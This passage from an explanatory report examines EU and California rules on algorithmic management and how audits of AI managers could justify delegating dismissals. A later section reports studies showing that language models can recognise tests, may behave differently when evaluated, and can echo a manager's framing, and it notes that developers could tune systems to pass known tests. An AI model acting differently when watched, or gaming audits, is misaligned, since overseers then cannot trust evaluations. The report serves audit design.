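The directive doesn't define undue pressure, so regulators and courts will have to decide what it means. Amazon's dispute with Washington State over the pace of work suggests how hard this can be. Article 12 protects only employees, even though self-employed riders face the same risks in traffic.

Platforms must inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing these systems, but the representatives can't veto a system. Under Article 13, the representatives can choose an expert to help them, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's costs if they are proportionate. An expert could ask what the software optimises and which alternatives the company rejected. Article 20 requires platforms to give workers a private way to contact one another, which matters for people who have no shared workplace.

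### Which countries met the deadline

By late November 2026, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had written the directive into national law, according to Human Rights Watch. Eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft, and France's labour minister had acknowledged that France would be late. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026) names the same three countries, but it is not an independent count because Simet and Bacciarelli, who wrote it, both work for Human Rights Watch. Legal 500 reported on 27 October that no country had fully transposed the directive. Some of the three may have finished after that date, or the Legal 500 report may have used a stricter test.

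On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to transpose the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. The Commission can now send late countries a formal warning and eventually take them to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose a lump sum and daily penalties. In 2025 the Court fined Germany €34 million over a whistle-blower directive, more than three years after its deadline. Such fines don't compensate workers. Because a directive binds governments, a courier in a late country generally can't sue a private platform for breaching it and has to rely on the GDPR and existing national law.

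The national laws will also differ. Poland missed the deadline, as Interia's *Minął unijny termin. Polsce grożą dotkliwe kary* (2026) reports, but its draft law goes further than the directive in some respects. It would let labour inspectors reclassify platform workers as employees and would apply the presumption of employment to the intermediaries that many platforms use.

Critics of the Greek government's bill fear that managers will sign whatever the software recommends, according to topontiki.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη στην αγορά εργασίας* (2026). They also expect companies to invoke commercial secrecy, and doubt that an understaffed labour inspectorate can examine complex software. The directive partly addresses the concern about secrecy by requiring that national courts be able to order the disclosure of confidential evidence. It also calls for training and technical expertise for the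 authorities that check employment status, but governments have to pay for both.

### The AI Act's employment rules

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also covers conventional employers. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI, including recruiting people, deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring and evaluating performance. A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people, as systems that score performance almost always do.

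Most of the obligations fall on the provider, usually the vendor that develops the system. The provider must manage the system's risks, check the training data for bias, write technical documentation and design the system to log its own operation. It must also make human oversight possible and tell customers how accurate the system is. Before selling an employment system, the provider must assess whether the system meets these requirements, which it does without an outside assessor.

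Employers that use a high-risk AI system at work must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. They must inform workers and their representatives before using it. A person affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The AI Act requires public bodies to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights, but most private employers don't have to.

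These duties were due to start in August 2026. According to National Law Review, an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Act's ban on AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since February 2025.

Mona, the AI agent that interviewed applicants for a barista job at a Stockholm café, would probably count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Andon Labs built Mona and runs the café, so it could be both provider and employer, in which case it would be assessing its own system for its own use.

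### The planned Quality Jobs Act

In December 2025 the European Parliament adopted a resolution asking the Commission for stronger safeguards against algorithmic management, according to Playtech's *Quality Jobs Act și managerul algoritmic* (2026). The resolution doesn't bind employers, and Parliament can't itself propose a law requiring these safeguards.

The European Commission had not published its Quality Jobs Act by 1 December 2026, when 800 workers rallied in Brussels to demand a strong one, according to EFBWW, the European federation of construction workers' unions. The best guide to the act's contents is therefore the consultation with unions and employers that the Commission opened on 20 July, announced in *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (European Commission, 2026). Algorithmic management is one of its five subjects, alongside health and safety, subcontracting,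 the transition to new kinds of jobs, and enforcement. Playtech reports that the Commission's aims include transparent automated decisions, human control and protection from excessive monitoring.

The Commission has not confirmed whether the Quality Jobs Act will be one directive or several, according to DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act*. In *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing from the Parliament's research service, Pape (2026) cautions that the Commission may not propose new measures in all five areas.

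Unions want binding rules. According to industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, the European Trade Union Confederation said the July proposals were not ambitious enough and objected that the Commission often lists non-legislative action as an option. Commission vice-president Roxana Mînzatu, who is responsible for the act, seemed to agree at a conference in October. She said guidance can be useful, but "rules are how we make sure that these rights remain a reality", according to the S&D Group's *S&D Conference on Quality Jobs*. Susanna Salovaara, who represents Finnish unions in Brussels, said in Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026) that she fears the political climate will weaken the result.

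In its article on collective bargaining, Social Europe proposes common minimum standards for all workers, with mandatory risk assessments, limits on surveillance and independent human review. A law setting such standards could cover software that follows fixed rules as well as AI. It could also require the human reviewer to be independent, which the Platform Work Directive does not.

Sathuluri reports that at the International Labour Organization's (ILO) annual conference in June 2025, employers and some governments argued that regulating algorithms would interfere in commercial law. The United States and China also considered the subject outside the ILO's mandate, while the EU, Chile and the workers' group replied that software that sets pay and discipline is a labour matter. The workers' side has the stronger argument, since a company that uses software to set pay or discipline workers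 is still making decisions about pay and discipline. The conference returned to platform work in June 2026. Because an ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it, European couriers would still depend mainly on EU and national law.

A more persuasive objection to a new EU law is that it could overlap with existing ones. A platform that uses AI to score couriers will already have to explain its decisions under the GDPR, the Platform Work Directive and the AI Act, each in slightly different terms. That is a good reason to let one document satisfy several laws. But the objection is weaker when the new law would protect warehouse workers, because the Platform Work Directive, the most detailed of the three, doesn't cover them.

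### Which duties produce evidence

Many of the directive's duties require platforms to write documents about themselves. The value of these documents to outsiders depends on whether anyone can compare them with other evidence.

| Duty | What outsiders receive | What they can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Data-protection assessment (Article 8) | The platform's own assessment, given to workers' representatives | Representatives' knowledge of how the system behaves |
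| Disclosure (Article 9) | The main parameters and their relative importance | Data that workers obtain and pool |
| Evaluation (Article 10) | Information about the platform's findings | Workers' complaints and pooled data |
| Reasons for a decision (Article 11) | The platform's account of one case | The worker's own records |
| Activity figures (Article 17) | Average hours and income, on request | Workers' pay records |
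| Court-ordered disclosure (Article 21) | Relevant evidence that the platform controls | Testimony and other documents |

Article 9 also lets workers transfer the data generated by their work, including ratings, to someone else, who can use it to check the platform's description of its system. Suppose a platform states that its score depends only on completed orders and customer ratings. A union collects data from 300 couriers and finds 40 pairs with almost identical orders and ratings, in which one courier declined far more offers than the other. If the courier who declined more offers has the lower score in 34 of the 40 pairs, the platform's description is probably incomplete. A result this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. The union would still have to rule out other differences, such as the hours each courier worked.

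The platform evaluates its own system under Article 10, and the directive doesn't require an outside auditor. Workers' representatives take part but have no explicit right to rerun the software or see the data behind the findings. Data protection authorities have stronger powers. They enforce Articles 7 to 11 on data protection matters and can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher limit of €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

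Court orders can produce the best evidence, but only if someone has brought a case and the evidence still exists. The directive contains no general duty to keep old versions of the software or the data behind past decisions. Such data can be lost, as happened when Glovo deleted shift data in Italy. The AI Act's logs may help from December 2027, although their six-month minimum retention period is short compared with the years that many of the Italian and Dutch cases took.

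The proposed Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission presents as simplification, could make evidence harder to obtain. It would change the GDPR to give employers more grounds to refuse data access requests, for example if a worker wants the data for an employment dispute. According to netzpolitik.org's *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, researchers at the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposed rules to four past cases, including those against Uber and Ola, and concluded that workers could have found it harder to win. This is a legal prediction by an institute linked to unions, and courts might read the new grounds narrowly. But Uber's drivers did use access requests to gather evidence about how the company managed them, and an employer could object to that kind of purpose under the proposal.

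### Who remains uncovered

Employees outside platform work have the largest gap in protection. The directive doesn't give a warehouse picker, shop assistant or call-centre worker the right to learn the weights in a score or to have a union expert examine it at the employer's expense. The AI Act will cover some of the software that manages them, but its definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. An automatic warning after an hour of idle time may therefore fall outside the Act, but a learned score that triggers the same warning would be covered. The GDPR would still apply to both.

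The remaining gaps affect platform workers who are self-employed or work in one of the 24 countries that had not transposed the directive by late November.

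## What evidence could justify delegating managerial authority

An employer that lets software make decisions about its staff gives up the chance to catch each mistake before it takes effect. Whether that is reasonable depends on how likely mistakes are, how much they hurt people and how easily someone can undo them. Documents, or any other single kind of evidence, rarely settle these questions.

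### What each kind of evidence can prove

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, such as policies and risk assessments | What the employer or vendor intended and knew | Whether the system works as described |
| Outcome data, such as dismissal rates by group | What happened to people | Why it happened |
| Paired tests that change one fact about a worker | Whether that fact changed the output in the tested cases | Untested cases, and other facts that stand in for the one changed |
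| Access to code, objectives and model internals | What the system optimises and which information it could use | Whether the data it receives are true |
| Continuous monitoring with tamper-evident logs | What the system did in real use | Anything that nobody logged |

An audit's value depends heavily on what the auditor is allowed to see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several forms of access. Black-box access lets the auditor only submit inputs and read the outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model itself, including its internal activity while it runs. "Outside-the-box" access covers surrounding material such as source code, training data and the developer's own test results. This material helps auditors trace a problem to someone's decision. In the workplace, it can also help them distinguish a measurement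 failure from a conflict of interest. Amazon's internal studies were valuable in this way because they recorded what its leaders knew when they refused to keep the pause on speed warnings.

Outcome data, such as the impact ratios in New York's bias audits and the pay records that Uber drivers pooled, seldom reveal causes, but a paired test can. Suppose an auditor makes two copies of each of 200 attendance records, identical except that one describes the worker as a union representative. The system treats both copies alike in 185 pairs. In 13 of the other 15, it recommends dismissal only for the copy that mentions the union role, and in 2 only for the copy that doesn't. If union status made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than 1 per cent of the time.

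A test that found no failure would be less conclusive than one that did. Casper and colleagues warn that changing a system's inputs often fails to identify what caused its output. A system that ignores the words "union representative" might still penalise absences on the days when the union meets. Auditors can also overlook the inputs that matter, and a developer who knows the tests can make the system pass them without fixing the flaw. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can rule out a failure.

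With white-box access, an auditor can also look for failures in a model's internal activity. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. Reading its answers could at best turn up no pandering. There would be stronger evidence against pandering if a classifier couldn't tell from the model's internal activity whether a user was conservative or liberal. An auditor could check in the same way whether an AI manager's internal activity contains information about a worker's pregnancy. However, a weak classifier might miss information that the model was using.

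Developers often refuse such access to protect trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could work at the developer's premises under confidentiality agreements, or run their analyses remotely without being able to copy the model. Financial auditors and nuclear inspectors already work under similar arrangements.

A log is tamper-evident if nobody can alter an old entry without leaving a trace. One way to do this is to give each entry a hash, a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash, so that changing one entry changes every later hash. If the employer sends the latest hash to a union or regulator each day, the union or regulator can check years later that the log hasn't been altered, without holding any worker's data in the meantime. Hashes can't restore deleted records, such as the shift data that Foodinho erased, so someone also has to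 keep a copy. They also can't show that an entry was true when it was recorded. If a faulty scanner misses a fifth of a picker's items, the total in the log will be wrong even if nobody tampers with it.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose software has dismissed several thousand people. An auditor investigates 300 of the dismissals, picked at random, and finds none wrongful. Some of the others may still be wrongful. If 1 per cent of all the dismissals were wrongful, the chance of drawing 300 sound ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. The usual convention is to reject any rate that has less than a 5 per cent chance of producing the result, so the auditor can rule out rates of 1 per cent or more but not lower ones.

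After *n* cases without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or about 3/*n*.

| Randomly chosen dismissals, none wrongful | Upper bound on the wrongful rate | Wrongful dismissals that 10,000 could include |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 300 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The last column gives the worst case that the sample can't exclude, and the actual number may be much lower. One wrongful dismissal among the 300 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6 per cent.

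The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every wrongful dismissal. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, managers who thought they were checking an AI tool's work caught only 41 per cent of the errors. If auditors did no better, they could find no wrongful dismissals in 300 cases even if 2.4 per cent of dismissals, or 240 in 10,000, were wrongful. Investigators who interview the worker and look for evidence beyond the software's own data should catch more, but each case will take them longer.

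A sample can also include too few of the people most at risk. If 15 of the 300 dismissed workers had a disability, the upper bound for disabled workers alone would be 18 per cent. An auditor worried about them should sample more of their cases. The auditor must also choose the cases, because an employer could leave out the bad ones.

### Why old samples expire

The 300 cases are evidence about the system that decided them. If the vendor replaces the language model, or the employer starts issuing warnings after two late arrivals instead of three, the auditor has no sample from the new system. An employer that dismisses 200 people a year and changes the model every six months gets only about 100 decisions from each version. Even if an auditor investigated all 100 and found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate for that version's future decisions would be 3 per cent, and by then the employer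 would be using another version.

Auditors can save some work by running old cases through the new version. If it reaches the same decision as the old version on 290 of the 300 dismissals, they can concentrate on the ten that differ. They also need to rerun the cases of workers the old version kept on, since the new one might dismiss some of them. Old cases are still a poor guide to new conditions, such as a different kind of scanner or a Christmas intake of inexperienced staff.

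Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading "within days or weeks". They recommend that auditors state the conditions on which each finding depends and withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions change. They also recommend periodic detailed audits, extra reviews after major changes and continuous automated monitoring. Their proposals concern the companies that develop the most capable models, but an employer that rents such a model also faces the problem of outdated findings and may not know when the developer has changed the model.

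Monitoring can be simple. Suppose a system has averaged four dismissal recommendations a week, and the employer suspends it whenever a week produces nine or more. If the recommendations are independent, chance alone would trigger a suspension about once a year. This rule would catch a sudden fault, but it would not detect a system that had always been unfair at a steady rate.

### What language models add

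A language model's recommendation may depend on how a manager phrases the question, whereas a fixed scoring rule always gives the same answer to the same record. Luna may have been influenced in this way when it recommended dismissal after a leading question. An auditor can test for this by varying only the manager's wording, from sympathetic to hostile. If the recommendation follows the manager's tone, it repeats the manager's opinion while appearing to be an independent one.

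Language models also usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same record can produce different recommendations on different runs. If a model recommends dismissal in 30 per cent of runs on a worker's record, a manager who wants to dismiss the worker and asks up to five times has an 83 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once. The log must therefore include every run, and the auditor must repeat each test often enough to separate the effect of a changed fact from random variation.

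A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about whether a transcript came from a test. Their main score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their company's older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Luna was reportedly running a later model from the same family when it recommended the dismissal.

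On transcripts from two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 answered "test" at most 5 per cent of the time when asked about the motive behind the exchange, but over 89 per cent of the time when asked about its origin. The two questions differ slightly in meaning, since a test can contain a realistic task, but an auditor who asked only one of them could badly misjudge what the model had recognised.

Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted while working. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly. Their transcripts came from general conversations and coding, not from managing staff, and they did not measure whether models behave differently once they recognise a test.

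However, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six models whose internal activity researchers can inspect. In all six, a simple classifier used that activity to separate test prompts from real ones better than chance, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale. The researchers also gave each model 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, three times each. At least 93.9 per cent of every model's responses contained no sign that it had recognised a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which responses would contain one. Some of the separation may reflect differences in style between real chats and test questions. But when the researchers artificially strengthened the internal signal in four of the models, those models mentioned being tested more often, which suggests that the signal is somehow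 connected to the idea of a test.

Heidari and colleagues also cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model's output so often mentioned being tested that the results were unreliable.

These findings weaken one argument for black-box audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit and claims that a black-box audit is guaranteed to reflect how a system behaves in practice. This holds for a fixed rule that receives the same inputs in the audit as in practice, but a language model might treat an invented employee with a tidy file more carefully than a real one.

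An employer can reduce this risk by first running the model on live cases alongside its human managers, without anyone acting on the output. The model then gets the same messy records it would get in real use, and investigators can check its recommendations against what they learn about each case. This trial can't show how workers would respond to the model's decisions, or how managers would learn to steer it.

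### Two safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Its writers break the main claim into narrower ones they can check, and state their assumptions and the conditions under which the argument no longer holds. Li and colleagues argue that if the evidence includes tests a model could recognise, the writers must allow for the possibility that the model will behave differently in real use. The table outlines one safety case for an AI that assigns shifts in a chain of shops and another for an AI that dismisses the staff.

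| Part of the case | Assigning shifts | Dismissing staff |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Schedules follow the law and the terms agreed with staff, and treat groups fairly | Each dismissal rests on true facts and a rule the worker knew, and is proportionate |
| Check on every decision | Software confirms notice, rest periods and hours | A person confirms the dates, earlier warnings and any protected absences |
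| Check on a random sample | Staff report whether their schedules were workable | Investigators examine the whole case and hear the worker |
| Paired tests | Change a worker's sex or family status | Change protected facts and the manager's wording, and repeat each run |
| Remedy for an error | Swap the shift before it starts | Appeal to someone independent, with pay in the meantime |
| The case lapses if | The objective or its weights change | The model, the policy or the source of the data changes |

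Delegating dismissal decisions requires more evidence than delegating scheduling, partly because dismissals are harder to check. A short program can check every schedule for 11 hours' rest between shifts, so nobody has to estimate the rate of violations from a sample. Programs can't confirm whether dismissing someone for five late arrivals was proportionate when their child was in hospital.

Decisions that can do more harm also need a lower error rate. Suppose a badly assigned shift costs a worker £50 and a wrongful dismissal costs £10,000. An employer that accepts errors in 1 per cent of shifts accepts an average loss to workers of 50p per decision. To keep the same average for dismissals, the employer could accept no more than one wrongful dismissal in 20,000. An auditor would need to check about 60,000 dismissals and find none wrongful to establish that rate, and hardly any employer will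 dismiss so many people under one version of a system.

A good appeal process reduces the evidence an employer needs before letting an AI dismiss people. If a quick, independent appeal with continued pay cut the cost of a wrongful dismissal to £500, the employer could tolerate one error in 1,000 cases, and about 3,000 cases without an error would be enough. Most employers will never have that many cases. Letting an AI dismiss people therefore has to be justified mainly by checks on each decision, and if a person does those checks properly, the AI is only making recommendations.

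Nobody asks human managers to prove an error rate of one in 20,000, so an employer might reasonably propose that the software match their record instead. Independent investigators could judge a sample of decisions without knowing whether a manager or the software had made them. If 5 per cent of the managers' dismissals and 1 per cent of the software's were wrongful, some people would wrongly lose their jobs if the employer insisted on human decisions. But the 200 managers in a chain each have their own faults, while a fault in shared software affects every branch at once. A worker who gets on badly with one manager can also move to another shop, but moving doesn't help if the same system runs both. The comparison should therefore include the worst results for any group or branch as well as the average.

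### Who could assess the evidence

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, said that industry cannot "simply grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405) regulates who may carry out an audit, and Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) lets the state officially designate some auditors as "independent verification organizations". Neither law requires anyone to have an audit, despite the CBS headline.

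Both laws appear to cover workplace systems. The text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) defines AI broadly, with no exception for employment. The relevant audits assess the controls a company needs for its AI system to comply with state law. SB 947 creates a need for such controls by requiring a human to corroborate some automated dismissals. An audit of an employer's review process should therefore count if the software is AI. Software that applies a fixed rule may not qualify, because the definition requires a system to "infer" how to produce its output.

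Such an audit could show that an employer's reviewers corroborated the software's output, as state law requires. It would not have to assess whether the targets were reasonable.

From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts these audits in California must first register with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not assess their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from joining the company for a year afterwards. The auditor's report must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access, which should help readers tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and the reporting rules don't require the company to show it to workers. An expert whom a union hires to check an employer's compliance may also have to register.

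Both laws allow the company to pay the auditor, although SB 813 bars designated auditors from accepting fees that depend on the result. SB 813 makes an audit that follows the state's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from the use of AI, so an employer could cite such an audit if a dismissed worker sues. An early draft would have given stronger protection by presuming that developers of certified systems had taken reasonable care.

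Governor Newsom has since brought some deadlines forward. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that the state must publish its criteria for designated auditors by 1 May 2027, but gives two different dates that year for opening the register. Another law signed that September does make independent audits compulsory, for child safety in companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

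Registration can't give an auditor access that the company refuses. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, based on how much the auditor takes on trust. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on information from the company. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth are not yet feasible. The auditor of a rented AI manager would have to trust two companies, because the employer holds the personnel records and the developer controls the model. Private auditors can only request access, so labour inspectors or data protection authorities may have to demand it.

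### Whether someone has to answer for the decision

Good test results might not be enough to justify letting software dismiss people. On one view, authority over someone's livelihood is legitimate only if whoever exercises it can give that person reasons, listen to the reply and answer for the decision if it was wrong. Telling a dismissed worker that 99 in 100 of the software's dismissals are sound doesn't give them a reason for their own dismissal or anyone to argue with about it.

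*Freedom under algorithms* (2025), a philosophical article, makes the related argument that people choose freely only if they can reasonably predict where their choices will lead. Complex algorithms make this harder because their outputs are difficult to predict and because workers lose the social cues that help them understand a human boss. The argument is weaker against a simple published rule, which may be easier to predict than a moody supervisor. Language models complicate the argument further because workers can talk to them. Luna told the employee who was late that arriving at 10.45 was "no problem at all", but that reply did not reliably indicate what would follow.

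A defender of delegation can reply that the employer supplies the accountability an AI manager lacks. The employer chose the system and can explain a decision, reinstate the worker, pay compensation and appear in court. Companies have long exercised authority through rules that no current manager wrote, and a worker dismissed under a clear attendance rule still receives a reason.

This reply works only if the employer knows the reason. Foodinho's general manager, called to testify in Milan, could not say how the company's old scoring system had worked. Language models can produce fluent explanations for their decisions, but Casper and colleagues note that these tend not to match the models' actual reasoning. An employer that pastes such an explanation into a dismissal letter can't be sure it is true. Human managers sometimes hide their reasons too, but a tribunal can question them under oath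 and compare their answers with what they wrote at the time.

An employer could meet the objection by having a named person decide whether the facts and the rule justify dismissal, without relying on the model's recommendation. That person would hear the worker first and could refuse to dismiss them. The employer could then defend the reasons as its own, regardless of why the model raised the case, but it would no longer have delegated the dismissal. However, the employer can let software schedule shifts and still answer for its decisions if staff have agreed the rules and a manager can explain them and correct a bad schedule before it takes effect.
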